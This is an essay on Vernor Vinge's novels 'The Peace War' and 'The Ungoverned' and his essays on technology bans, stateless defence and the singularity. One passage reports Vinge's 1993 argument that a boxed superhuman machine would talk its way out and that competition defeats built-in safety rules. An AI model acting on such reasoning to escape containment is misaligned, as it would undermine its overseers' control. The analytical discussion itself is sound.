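# Vernor Vinge's "The Peace War" and "The Ungoverned": banning dangerous technology by force, and living without a government

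## How does the Peace Authority ban technology, and why does the ban fail?

"The Peace War" is a science fiction novel about an organisation that ends war by force and then outlaws technical progress to keep war from returning. Its author, Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), was an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist who taught at San Diego State University. He was also the first writer to popularise the idea of the singularity, his name for the point when minds greater than human arise and nobody can foresee what comes next.

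*The Peace War* ran in the magazine *Analog* in four parts from May to August 1984, according to Telltale Books' catalogue entry, and Bluejay Books published it as a book that August. It was a finalist for the Hugo Award the following year. "The Ungoverned", a 1985 novella, takes place in the same world some decades later, when the Peace Authority is gone and part of North America lives without any government. A third story, the 1986 novel "Marooned in Realtime", follows a few survivors into the far future. Baen Books collected all three as "Across Realtime" in 1991.

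The Peace Authority demands of everyone what later writers call relinquishment, which means giving up the development of a technology because people judge it too dangerous. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, popularised the word in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He thought defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against, so the remaining option was to stop some of the work at its source, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

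Joy had in mind the precedent of biological and chemical weapons. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and without conditions, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 made the renunciation of both kinds of weapon part of international law. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the website Extropy.org, dismissed Joy's ideas about relinquishment as unrealistic. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were coming anyway and needed ethical guidelines and oversight.

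Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, describes Joy's idea as voluntary relinquishment, and nobody in that exchange proposed conquest. Joy looked back with regret to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American proposal of the 1940s to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the report had found a way to prevent a secret arms race "without resorting to armed world government". Sixteen years before Joy wrote, Vinge had imagined an armed world government, the Peace Authority, which imposes relinquishment on everyone and can punish those who refuse.

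### The seizure of power

The Authority's power rests on one invention. In the novel's version of 1997, Paul Hoehler, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, discovers how to make a bobble, a perfectly reflective, impenetrable sphere that an operator can create around people, weapons or whole cities from a distance. A bobble weighs as much as whatever is inside it (Jeapes, 2008, *Bobbles*). The one over Vandenberg, on the Californian coast, is a dome at least twenty kilometres across, and local farmers are said to lay out their fields to catch the sunlight it reflects.

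The plot depends on what happens inside a bobble, and for fifty years almost everyone is wrong about it. Switzer (2014), in a review of *The Peace War*, quotes the novel's accepted theory that bobbles are partitions "separating the in- and outside of their surfaces into distinct universes", with only gravity crossing between them. In the novel's example, a bobble closed around a nuclear missile over the Arctic and fell to earth near the missile's target at Tucson, and the warhead supposedly exploded harmlessly in the other universe. People also thought bobbles were permanent and, according to the *Across Realtime* entry in the fan encyclopedia Tropedia, assumed that anyone inside died when the oxygen ran out. So when the Authority bobbled a city, it had good reason to think it was killing the inhabitants.

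The managers at Livermore take Hoehler's discovery and use it as a weapon. Readers disagree about how innocent they were of the war that followed. *Der Friedenskrieg* (Vinge, 2019), the novel's current German edition, opens with Allison Parker, an Air Force reconnaissance specialist, on a hastily ordered orbital flight to find out whether the Soviet Union is preparing an attack. She finds no sign of it. The alarm had come from faulty readings by a detector at Livermore, part of the same project that Hoehler, her boyfriend, had been warning her about. On her own initiative she also scans the laboratory and finds a reactor missing from the military's lists, next to underground spheres that her instruments cannot penetrate. A bobble encloses her spacecraft before she can report any of this.

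The review blog The Alexandrian treats as fact the inference that the laboratory sets off the Third World War and then uses bobbles to end it. In Fantasy Book Cafe's review of *The Peace War*, the scientists step into a Soviet-American showdown that was already under way. Parker's flight favours the first reading, though her only evidence is sensor data and the suspicions of a man who would not fully explain them.

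The war is brief. The managers name themselves the Peace Authority and enclose the world's weapons and military bases in bobbles, along with some cities and governments. Armies lose their commanders, their weapons and their contact with one another, so nobody is left who can resist.

Plagues then kill billions of people, according to BigEnk (2025), a reader's review of *The Peace War*. By 2048, when the main story begins, two thirds of the people in California are over fifty, disease has left many survivors sterile, and a county of seven thousand is considered thriving. The novel does not settle who was to blame. BigEnk's summary of the whole book gives both the Authority and a group of rebel biochemical engineers as possible culprits. Miguel Rosas, a deputy sheriff whose twin sisters died before they were twenty and never looked older than ten, is sure he knows who was responsible but never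 talks about it. Vinge does not name the culprit in the scene where Rosas remembers his sisters.

Any verdict on the regime depends partly on who released the plagues. If rebels did, the Authority's later ban on biology is a response to a real catastrophe. If the Authority did, it killed most of mankind and now claims to have saved it. Either way, the ban also prevents research that might cure the sick.

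The founders had a case. As The Alexandrian reads them, they honestly believed that the arms race could only end in mankind's destruction and that technical progress inevitably fed it. If both beliefs are true, disarmament alone is not enough, because another laboratory will invent another weapon. The bobble itself came from such a laboratory. The founders also delivered the peace they promised. Minor Thoughts' *The Peace War* notes that few people remember war by 2048. Tropedia classes Hamilton Avery, one of the Authority's leaders, as a well-intentioned extremist.

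The Authority also had a self-interested reason for the ban. It ruled because it alone could make bobbles, and any physicist left free to work might learn to make them too. The ban served both motives, so they are hard to separate.

### What the ban covered, and what it missed

Accounts differ on how much the Peace Authority bans. Kirkus Reviews (1984) lists high-energy devices and biological research. BigEnk describes a ban on any technological research or fabrication, and couchtomoon (2015), in *Bobble Warfare*, adds that medicine is prohibited and daily supplies are short. Kirkus's narrower account fits the opening chapters best, because they are full of technology.

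They take place at a shopping bazaar in Santa Ynez, near the Vandenberg dome. Vinge shows the following on sale or in use there and in the local police station:

| Area | What the opening chapters show |
|---|---|
| Transport | Shoppers come by horse and wagon. The Authority's freighters run along the old highway, and one big diesel hauls liquefied natural gas to its enclave in Los Angeles. |
| Electronics | Stallholders sell computer games and holographic displays. The police have stun guns, infrared cameras and video calls over optical fibre. |
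| Medicine | Children sicken and stop growing, and their families can do nothing about it. |

The contrast on the road suggests that only the Authority may have engines and fuel in quantity, though no character in these scenes states such a rule. Electronics are plainly not reserved for the Authority, since the Tinkers, inventors who keep developing technology beyond what it allows, have a whole street of the bazaar to themselves. They sell their gadgets openly, within sight of the Authority's trucks, but keep their best work at home, so reviewers' usual description of them as an underground is half right.

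The best Tinker is an old man in the hills who calls himself Paul Naismith. He is Hoehler, who has been in hiding since the Peace Authority seized power. His hearing aid filters out his own heartbeat and lets him follow a conversation in the next room. He mainly sells algorithms, though, and a compression method he sold to other Tinkers makes the region's video calls possible.

The Authority probably had reasons for banning some technologies and not others. Making a bobble took gigajoules of energy, so banning large power sources protected its monopoly. Banning biology guarded against another plague. A chess machine didn't seem to threaten the monopoly or risk a plague.

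The Authority could also watch for people crossing this line. Joy, writing about real treaties, argued that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity looks like a legitimate one. He thought nuclear weapons were comparatively easy to monitor, since radioactivity is simple to measure and tests are hard to hide, whereas ideas need no mining or refining and anyone can copy them. In Vinge's novel, Parker recognises a secret reactor from orbit by its profile. Nobody could find Naismith's algorithms that way, and they run on the same device that a sheriff uses to make a telephone call.

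The Authority rules by threatening to bobble anyone who rejects it, and the Fantasy Book Cafe reviewer notes that it removes engineers and scientists capable of building advanced industry along with the dissidents. It governs little beyond that, and national governments are weak where it allows them at all. In Los Angeles, local lords live behind electric fences and machine-gun nests, and the lit towers of the Authority's enclave stand among the ruins. Santa Ynez buys its policing from a private company. This spares the Authority the work of administering a planet, but it also leaves few officials in a place like Santa Ynez to notice what an inventor is doing in a back room.

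### Why it fails

The Authority's first mistake was to misunderstand its own weapon. In 2048 the bobble around Parker's spacecraft bursts, one of the first to do so, and Vinge tells the scene from her point of view. She is gliding down over California when she hears metal tear, and she finds the craft at the bottom of a crater, among trees, with roots and undergrowth lying on top of it. She wonders only much later how bushes could have fallen on a crashing spaceship. Evidently they had grown around the sphere for half a century, while no time passed for her inside it, and dropped into the hole when it vanished.

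A bobble therefore stops time inside it until it bursts, rather than sealing its contents in another universe. The early ones burst after roughly fifty years, at a moment their makers could neither set nor predict. This undoes the founding achievement of the Authority, which had only stored the armies of 1997, not destroyed them. The soldiers would come out "unharmed and unchanged", as Kirkus Reviews puts it. The Tucson missile also becomes alarming, because its warhead never exploded in another universe and has yet to go off.

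Science fiction readers in 1984 already had a clue that the Authority's force fields stop time. Larry Niven had argued in his 1966 novel "World of Ptavvs" that a field which stops time would have to be impenetrable and perfectly reflective, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *stasis field*. The Authority had the same clue for fifty years, because its own fields were mirrors, some as large as mountains.

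The reviewers do not explain why the Authority never worked this out, but the ban is a likely reason. Although it was meant to hold back everyone else, it seems to have held back the Authority most. The Authority had driven the man who best understood bobbles into hiding and spent decades getting rid of people with similar training. With no rival to fear, it also had little reason to examine a weapon that worked.

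The Tinkers could not use much power, so they became good at making things that need very little of it. The Minor Thoughts reviewer counts this picture of invention under severe restriction among the book's pleasures. Their inventions included weapons such as the bullets Tropedia describes, which steer themselves to targets chosen in advance, so that a Tinker can fire a burst in roughly the right direction and hit twenty men.

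The decisive result is a second bobble generator. The Authority still relies on the original design, which is at least the size of a house and needs a great deal of power. Naismith works out how to make bobbles of any size with little energy, and how to choose in advance how long they will last. He is helped by his apprentice Wili, a sickly orphan and thief from Los Angeles with an exceptional gift for mathematics. Naismith took him on after watching him win a computer game about orbital flight without a processor to help him. Wili learns to join his mind to computers and breaks into the Authority's communications. The Authority loses, and Switzer thinks the rebels had a chance against its superior forces because of this link between mind and machine, which came from the one branch of technology that the Authority had let through.

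Not all of this follows from the ban. The bobbles would have burst under any policy, but the rest of the chain depends heavily on two people, Naismith and a boy genius. In the opening chapters Rosas tells the sheriff that central California will slide backwards once Naismith dies, and that Tinkers as far away as Medford and Norcross are frantic at the thought of losing him without a successor. By their own reckoning, fifty years of prohibition had left the region's progress dependent on one old man. BigEnk finds the boy genius trite, and The Alexandrian complains of plot connections that Vinge has visibly forced. Those are literary objections, but they also bear on the argument, because if the ban fails only when a prodigy happens to wander into the right bazaar, it might plausibly have succeeded.

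The rebels attack the Authority's power supply. The Tinkers cannot match the Authority's forces, and as long as its generator runs, the Authority can bobble them wherever it finds them. But the generator needs enormous amounts of energy from fixed power plants. Naismith and Wili therefore plan to enclose those plants in their own bobbles, since a reactor on which time has stopped delivers no current. The attack brings the Authority down. At the end of the book, Allison Parker, who fought on the winning side, hopes to restore a government like that of the twentieth-century United States. Vinge (1987) later had to explain this hope to disappointed readers in *Vinge explains The Peace War ending*.

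## How does a society with no government defend itself in "The Ungoverned"?

Vinge explained Parker's hope in the autumn 1987 issue of *Prometheus*, the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, a group of libertarian science fiction readers. He wrote that she is decent and intelligent, but that in her own experience she was an Air Force officer until a few weeks earlier. Since arriving in the future, she has been in hiding, away from the societies she is judging.

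Parker is judging anarcho-capitalism, a proposed system with no state, in which competing private firms sell policing, courts and defence. Vinge thought many people in the twentieth century would find it as unstable as a thirteenth-century Norman would have found democracy. He had wanted to spell out the arguments against it "and then step on them", but he put the reply in a separate story, "The Ungoverned", and apologised for doing so. He described that story as "maybe too polemical".

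The novella is therefore openly an argument, and Vinge chose the forces on both sides. Greenberg and Tier later reprinted it in *Give Me Liberty*, an anthology mostly about doing without government, and Tier suggests in his *Introduction* that the reader's heart can only lie with "the truly free people". A more detached reader might ask how much of the victory comes from the institutions Vinge describes and how much from other circumstances he set up.

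### Policing by contract

The story takes place in Kansas, part of the stateless region known as the ungoverned lands. Residents who want police pay a protection firm, a private company that polices and insures its customers, and also sign up with a private court. Al's Protection Racket, a small firm in Manhattan, Kansas, has about 20,000 customers, who give up the right to bear arms. It works with a court company called Midwest Jurisprudence. Al's biggest competitor, Justice, Inc., encourages its customers to buy handguns. The law varies with the contract, so Midwest forbids indentured servitude, for example, while Justice, Inc. may allow it.

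Al Swensen's firm could not fight a large gang, so for fifteen years he has paid premiums to the Michigan State Police, a private company trading on an old name, for cover against large-scale violence. When he calls for help, the company sends one man, Lieutenant Wil Brierson, with a pistol. Brierson's job is to find out what the contract requires of the company and do it.

Vinge took much of this from economics. David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* (1989, first published in 1973) tries to describe how a full anarcho-capitalist society would work. In Friedman's main example, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a man's television disappears and his agency traces it to a customer of another agency. The two agencies could fight over it, but fighting is expensive, and an agency that fights must raise its prices and lose customers to a cheaper rival. So they take the case to an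 arbitrator. Once the system is well established, each pair of agencies agrees in advance which court will settle their disputes.

Jake Schwartz, a farmer outside Manhattan, hates the result of one such case. He had a contract with Justice, Inc. when his drunken son killed one of Al's customers. The agreement between the two legal systems had no clause for leniency, and the son faces a long time locked up. Schwartz swore never to contract his rights to a court again. He "went armadillo", the local term for dropping all coverage and defending one's own land, and has since spent everything his rich farm earns on weapons.

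Insurance is supposed to keep the firms careful. In *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society*, an appreciation written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Grossberg points out that Brierson's company has to reimburse customers for their losses, so it saves money if less property burns. The novella gives a small example of this when, six months after the war, Al is still pursuing the Michigan State Police over bullet holes in outbuildings. But the same contracts also give the company a reason to fight. During the invasion Roberto Richardson, an arms manufacturer who owes Brierson a favour, advises him to let the invaders in, because resistance will cost lives and property and the invaders will turn into "happy anarchists" within twenty years. Brierson refuses because his company sells reliability, and he sees surrender as a default like any other.

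### The invasion

The Republic of New Mexico prepares its attack by exploiting contract law. Over three years its agents buy farms around Manhattan, sign up with Al and Midwest Jurisprudence, and truck in poor labourers from the Republic's cities. Many of the labourers also sign up. The agents then shut the labourers' families in camps, beat a Red Cross official who arrives with a judge's writ, and cancel their own policies. The labourers who signed are still Al's customers, so he and the Michigan State Police owe them a rescue, which New Mexico can present as an attack on its settlers. Three labourers escape and walk fifteen kilometres to beg Al not to honour the contract.

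Edward Strong, the presidential adviser who planned the invasion, assumes that the protection firms are gangs, that their customers are victims, and that most of those customers will welcome a chance to vote. He grew up as poor as the labourers and means to give them farms. The only threat he takes seriously is the Tinkers' electronics. For six hours he seems to be right. His army advances 180 kilometres and loses only a motorcycle, in a collision, and a helicopter. He blames mechanical failure for the helicopter, but it was lost because it had drifted over Schwartz's fence.

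Strong has no government to defeat. His tanks head for Manhattan and Topeka because those are the closest things to cities, but neither is a capital, and nobody in either could sign a surrender that bound the neighboring farms. The directors of the Michigan State Police could surrender only their own company, and at least ten other firms are as powerful. Brierson, by now a prisoner, reasons that a state is something like one enormous corporation, so threatening its leaders would achieve far more than threatening his own company's board.

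The resistance begins with Kiki van Steen, a fourteen-year-old war-games enthusiast who works for Al. From old army tunnels beyond Schwartz's farm, she and Al's men fire a few mortar rounds at the tanks. The aircraft that go after them also destroy a robot gun on Schwartz's land, and his hidden lasers and rockets then wreck the aircraft and most of the column. The army bombards the farm with artillery and bombs and sends in at least a hundred tanks, followed by infantry. A three-kiloton nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation then rises more than 500 metres above the hillside and explodes, killing about 2,000 soldiers.

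Most of the army survives the bomb, which by Richardson's estimate destroyed a fifth of the armour. In the confusion, Brierson seizes the command van where Strong was questioning him and looks for a way to reach the Republic's leaders. He settles on tornado killers, missiles that weather companies keep on farms across the region to break up tornadoes by creating bobbles inside them. With minor software changes, one of these missiles can carry a tonne hundreds of kilometres and deliver it very accurately. The receptionist at Topeka's weather company asks whether Brierson is a customer and tells him the idea is improper. He jabs at the directory, reaches a five-year-old girl, and dictates his plan to her until a New Mexican soldier shoots him in the head.

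The girl's family, the Trasks, steal a tornado killer and fly it into the roof of the mansion where President Hastings Martinez is staying, with a painted message that the next one will be for real. Within twelve hours the troops are heading south.

### Friedman's hard problem

Friedman called his chapter on this subject "National Defense: The Hard Problem". A protection firm can refuse to chase a burglar for someone who hasn't paid, but it can't stop an army at the Arkansas River only for its customers. Each farmer therefore does best by letting the others pay, and together they may buy too little defence or none. Economists call such a service a public good, and Hummel, Friedman's friend and critic, calls national defence the "quintessential" example.

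Friedman thinks people might be able to pay for defence voluntarily but admits that he has not proved it. If defence could be funded only through taxes, he would keep that last piece of government, and he "would rather pay them to Washington than to Moscow". Henderson (2009) quotes the chapter's ending and admires Friedman for using the chapter to argue against his own side.

Vinge's Kansans do repel an army. It helps to list what they used and why they had it:

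| Who | What they contributed | Why they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan State Police | About thirty assault aircraft, most of the fixed-wing ones far away in the Yukon | To protect customers from gangs |
| Jake Schwartz | Lasers, rockets and a nuclear weapon | To keep everyone off his farm |
| Kiki van Steen | Satellite images and software for tracking armies | A hobby |
| The Trask family | A stolen tornado killer | The weather company rented space for it |

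The police company's aircraft are the only defence that its customers paid for together, and they do little. Al compares the company to a bank that backs its promises with force instead of gold, and the invasion to a run on the bank. According to Richardson, Brierson's employers saved a few million by not buying torpedoes, assault craft and tanks from him. Vinge openly shows this shortage of shared defence, which Friedman's problem would lead us to expect.

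The economist Murray Rothbard argues, in a passage that EconLog (2009) quotes, that if a police firm turned to extortion, the other firms would band together and put it down. Brierson sees New Mexico in much the same way, as a gang with unusual power and self-righteousness, and he expects other firms to lend him aircraft. One firm does supply transport and weapons to a club of cyborgs raiding New Mexico's supply lines. But hours into the invasion, the Michigan State Police have only a few aircraft flying around the tip of the advance.

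Kansas survives mostly because of equipment that people had acquired for other reasons. This solves part of the problem, because nobody has to persuade the neighbours to share the cost of a weapon its owner wanted anyway. It doesn't ensure that there will be enough weapons in the right place, or that their owners will use them for anyone else. The weather company has missiles that could save the whole region but won't launch one for a man who is not a customer. The Trasks get round this by theft, and the company has Al arrest them, then reconsiders and drops the charges. It then starts selling emergency control of its missiles, but whoever buys that will still be protecting neighbours who have paid nothing.

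Vinge also chose an enemy that is easier to resist than it might have been. The Republic wants Kansas intact, so its tanks avoid houses. It has elections, a conscript army and a public that can watch the war on the news, and it depends on Tinkers, many of them in the ungoverned lands, for its best electronics. It has never used nuclear weapons, even in its long war over water with its feudal neighbour Aztlán. Two thousand dead is a modest loss by that war's standards, so the Republic could have carried on, but its leaders take fright and stop. The Soviet Union, which Friedman had in mind, could have answered Schwartz's nuclear bomb with thousands of its own.

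The defense also depends a good deal on luck. Schwartz happens to live on the army's route, though Kiki makes the most of it, and Brierson's blind call happens to reach a family with access to a missile. But Vinge rules out some easy solutions. The Republic's army carries devices that prevent anyone from creating a bobble near its troops, so the Kansans cannot enclose it in one, as the Peace Authority would have done. Richardson cannot lend them weapons either, because the Republic and its fronts have already bought options on his next four months of production.

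### What the bomb costs the neighbours

The ungoverned lands have a kind of ban on nuclear weapons. No legal service allows them, and anyone may attack an armadillo who advertises having one. Midwest Jurisprudence would drop the Michigan State Police if the company used one. But nobody inspects a farm like Schwartz's. Brierson's company comes across a nuclear weapon every so often. None of Schwartz's neighbours knew about his, and Al thinks they would have lynched him if they had.

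Schwartz's bomb is a poor deterrent because it is secret. New Mexico invades because it doesn't know the bomb exists. To prevent the invasion, Schwartz would have had to announce the bomb beforehand, and his neighbours would then have acted against him. After it goes off, the generals wrongly conclude that ordinary Kansas farmers accept nuclear war as a matter of course, and this belief helps to drive them out.

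People nearby bear the risk in any case. Brierson reckons that everyone within two kilometres of the explosion is dead, and he tries not to think about how many were Al's customers. Vinge never gives a number, and he doesn't return to the captive labourers, whose contracts supplied the pretext for the war. Their barracks stood somewhere north of the command van, which was less than seven kilometres from the farm and took a sizeable dose of radiation. Grossberg praises the story's free people for defending themselves with minimal violence. That description fits the Trasks' missile much better than Schwartz's bomb.

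Insurance also fails here. A protection firm has to worry about claims, but Schwartz has no insurer to pay his victims, raise his premiums or ask what he keeps in his cellar. Vinge has already shown the harm a drunken young man in that family could do even without a nuclear weapon. Slate Star Codex objects to Friedman that protection agencies would practise constant brinkmanship, because seeming a little crazy gives them an advantage. Schwartz has what look like human skulls over his gate. By the end of the story he is a celebrity, planning a worldwide club of armadillos with Kiki, and Brierson expects trouble for his company.

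### Vinge's own conditions

In an interview with *Prometheus* (1999), Vinge said that he grew up in liberal academic circles and largely accepted their views until he met some articulate libertarians around the 1980s. He thought about their ideas constantly for about six months. Friedman's book was central to his thinking and persuaded him that there could be a coherent model of a society without government. He had already tried to imagine an anarchy in the 1960s story "Conquest by Default", where umpires break up any group that becomes too powerful, a device he later called magic.

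He also praised people who respond aggressively to a violent threat instead of hoping that it will fall on someone else, though he suspected that he would not be one of them. The Trasks respond this way even though they owe Brierson nothing. Friedman's problem would be much easier to solve in a population full of people like them.

Vinge told *Prometheus* that anarcho-capitalism was much more likely to work in peaceful surroundings than in extremely chaotic or violent ones, and that high technology and enough wealth to keep people from the edge of death made it much more feasible. He gave the ungoverned lands all of these advantages. They have had a generation of peace, and servants are so scarce that an apprentice butler can earn more than some junior police officers.

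Vinge included the invasion because he wanted a story with action. He thought a working anarcho-capitalist society would be sedate, so the shooting had to come from a nation state. The invasion puts the society in the violent conditions he thought suited it least, but only for about three days. In the novella, Richardson worries that the nuclear attack could harden the New Mexicans for a holy war like the one they had fought for years along the Colorado, but they go home instead.

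## What did Vinge himself think about central control of technology?

The plots of the two stories don't necessarily show what Vinge expected of real governments, even though the Peace Authority loses and the New Mexicans go home. His opinions are easier to find in his essays, talks and interviews from the 1990s onwards, most of which concern the singularity. He discussed several times whether any government could stop a technology, and his answer hardly changed in twenty years.

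### Why he thought bans fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge argued that if technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". He expected this to happen within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought laws against thinking machines, like those in Frank Herbert's novel "Dune", would fail in reality. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

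Vinge gave this argument one paragraph and did not list its assumptions. It appears to rest on four:

- Each advance in automation pays off soon, well before anyone reaches superhuman intelligence.
- Some capable group stays outside the ban or can hide from it.
- That group can carry on without the people who obey.
- Fear of the final result does not outweigh the advantage of the next step.

The assumption about fear needs explaining, because a government that dreaded superhuman machines would gain nothing by building them before its rival did. If all governments felt that way, each would be glad to stop as long as the others did too, and they would mainly need a way to trust one another. Vinge's answer, given elsewhere in the paper, is that nobody has to decide to build the dangerous machine. People choose the next useful improvement, and he expected the decisive one to surprise even the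 researchers, whom he imagined protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". A ban would therefore have to start with ordinary, profitable automation, long before anyone reached the machines that governments fear.

The assumptions about the group outside the ban are easier to attack. Ralph Merkle, an adviser to the Foresight Institute, makes a similar argument against Bill Joy's idea of relinquishment in the institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He says that relinquishment must be "absolutely 100 percent effective" to work at all, because even if it is 99.99 per cent effective, the 0.01 per cent who ignore it will develop the technology. That is true only if the 0.01 per cent can do so by themselves. Paul Naismith can, with one apprentice and a house in the hills, but a group that small could not develop a technology that needs thousands of specialists and enormous factories.

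Vinge's forecast relied on computer hardware, which does need factories. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he described how hardware progress might stop before reaching any physical limit. Large software projects keep failing, customers lose interest in faster machines they can't use, and manufacturers slow down. He was thinking of bad software rather than laws, but if a shortage of customers could end the trend, a government that controlled the factories or the customers might be able to end it too.

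By writing "merely", Vinge also gave no credit to delay as a benefit of a ban. If a ban means that someone else gets the technology ten years later, people have ten more years to prepare. Vinge did care about speed. In comments he added in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or longer. He thought people could plan for the soft kind much more easily. His views are consistent, because delaying a transition is different from slowing it down, but anyone who wants time to prepare would probably value both a later start and a slower transition.

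The 1993 argument doesn't cover the case Vinge had imagined in "The Peace War", where one power rules everybody and there is no foreign country where the work could continue. He addressed this case later in *time will tell*, an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*. Marshall asked why Vinge did not want to stop the singularity. Was it because the repression would be worse than the singularity, because the benefits outweighed the harm, or because it would happen anyway? Vinge replied that, if the technology is possible, he didn't think any tyranny could stop it. He said better computing is such an "immense win" for almost everything people do that only nuclear war or a similar catastrophe could stop or slow it. He also thought that the singularity would probably be very good for humanity. He did not address the moral objection to repression that Marshall had suggested.

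### What he wanted instead

Vinge thought competition would defeat safety measures as well as bans. In the 1993 paper he considered building rules into a superhuman machine, like the laws that govern Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so people competing with each other would favour the dangerous version. He also doubted that locking the machine up would work, since a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out.

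This left him with few things to recommend. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things set off, and thought people were still free to "establish initial conditions" that made a bad outcome less likely. He hoped most for intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend human minds, which is roughly what Wili does in "The Peace War". In notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he wrote that there are very good arguments that banning forms of research is futile. Amplification might instead let researchers keep up with events and have some control over them. Nobody could ban secret military work on it, so he wanted much more public research and wanted as many people as possible to share the benefits.

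Vinge was not sure that amplifying human intelligence was safe. He accepted his friend Mike Gannis's objection that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage", while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. In 1993 he had already conceded that amplifying individuals could create a sinister elite, and that he could promise only more options.

Vinge expected competition to defeat a ban, but the same competition could also produce the outcome he feared most. In the late 1990s the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the singularity from several writers, and Vinge replied to them. In his reply he imagined two states with military programmes for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few final hours, when both take very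 large risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". The scenario could be a strong reason for the two states to make an agreement, but Vinge did not propose one there.

One of the commentators, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge felt strongly drawn to this view and said that his bias ought to make him careful. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and bound to happen, whether or not either claim was true, but added that sometimes both are true. His later answer to Marshall made the same two claims, so his warning applies to it.

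### Dangers without a remedy

*Superhuman Imagination*, Mike Godwin's 2007 interview with Vinge in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, contains three claims that bear on the Peace Authority.

Vinge thought governments would have "a very hard time blocking the Singularity", except by blowing up the world. He found it somewhat more plausible that they might pervert it, and pointed to his 1999 novel "A Deepness in the Sky", in which a government uses technology to create a new kind of tyranny.

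Godwin then asked what might prevent the singularity. Vinge named nuclear war between states as the most likely threat to mankind's existence, especially under mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. He described 1970 to 1990 as a "narrow passage" in which tens of thousands of weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without anyone making a political decision to start a war. He thought a return to that situation was very plausible.

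Vinge expected terrorism to become an existential threat eventually, unless states destroyed everyone or a singularity came first. In the extreme case, technology would let "anyone having a bad hair day" devastate continents.

The founders of the Peace Authority feared both the arms race and the technical progress behind it, and they could have cited much of this. Vinge published the novel in the middle of the twenty years he later called a narrow passage. His remark about terrorism goes beyond the founders' fear, because it means that disarming governments would not be enough. He agreed with much of their account of the danger but had no faith in their remedy, which would not last if he was right about governments.

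The tension is real, but it is smaller than it looks because Vinge tied the terrorist threat to a future in which the singularity never arrives. He called the singularity perhaps "the most likely of the noncatastrophes", and he seems to have seen it partly as a way past the danger. That would work only if the singularity came first, and he didn't estimate the odds of that in the interview.

Vinge also blamed government planners, whereas the Authority blamed inventors and suppressed what they might discover. In *MADness* (2013), a short essay for the website Edge, he wrote that a small number of "Breakers" have more leverage than the far more numerous "Makers", so cheap weapons of mass destruction would be frightening. Mutual assured destruction frightened him more, because it sets hundreds of thousands of the most creative Makers to work on a war nobody can survive. He thought the world had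 got through the twentieth century more by luck than wisdom. He urged the public to resist the doctrine if it returned, and scholars to study how unintended wars begin, especially the First World War.

Vinge was hopeful but vague about the smaller Breakers. In notes for a talk on technology and populism, Vinge (2010) wrote that almost every technical advance gives bad actors even more power. He thought a broad, good-natured populism, with millions or billions of people connected by networks, might be the only thing that could give the Makers an advantage. His evidence was that vandals hadn't crippled Wikipedia, though ten years earlier he would have expected them to. This is rather thin support, since nobody can undo an engineered plague in a minute, as an editor can with damage to an encyclopedia article.

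In the 2007 talk, Vinge recommended building self-sufficient settlements in space so that one disaster could not kill everyone. The first step was to make launches at least ten times cheaper. The Authority would certainly have forbidden this plan, and Vinge admitted that cheap access to space is "very close to having a WMD capability". He was willing to accept this hopefully small risk for greater safety in the long run.

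### A shortened quotation

In 2025, after Vinge's death, *Reason* reported on papers from a 1982 FBI investigation of him. According to the papers, he might have been in contact with another computer engineer, who was the subject of an espionage inquiry. *FBI Spied on Libertarian Sci-Fi Author Vernor Vinge In 'Espionage' Case* argues that he was obviously no supporter of socialist revolution. As evidence, it quotes a shortened passage from the *Reason* interview, in which he says that the millions of people who keep the economy going are "more diverse and distributed and resourceful and even coordinated than any government".

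Vinge did say those words, but an ellipsis in the article joins two sentences and leaves out how the first one began. Godwin had asked about pervasive monitoring. Vinge answered that states have a national interest in providing "the illusion of freedom" for the millions of people who must be happy and creative for the economy to work. He followed this with the sentence about how resourceful those people are, and added that free markets already have this power and computer networks give it an enormous boost. He said the illusion might eventually have to be "more like the real thing than any society has ever achieved".

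The short version makes him sound confident that markets beat governments. In the full version, governments try to fake freedom for their own economic reasons, and he suggests they may have to provide something close to real freedom. He was hopeful about this, but he raised it only as a possibility, just after describing an "implacable government interest" in control. The 2025 article also reports that he told *Prometheus* in 1987 that "The Peace War" was meant to make the case for anarcho-capitalism. His letter of that year complicates this, because in it he apologised for leaving the defence of that system to "The Ungoverned".

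### What happens to the freed world

Vinge returned to the world of the two stories in "Marooned in Realtime" (1986). In the 23rd century, everyone on Earth disappears except the people inside bobbles. They come out to an empty planet, and some of them use bobbles to travel forward in time together, hoping to collect enough survivors to start again. Wil Brierson, the police lieutenant from "The Ungoverned", is there because a criminal bobbled him during an investigation. He has to solve the murder of Marta Korolev, who was deliberately shut out of the group's bobble and lived out her life alone while the others skipped ahead.

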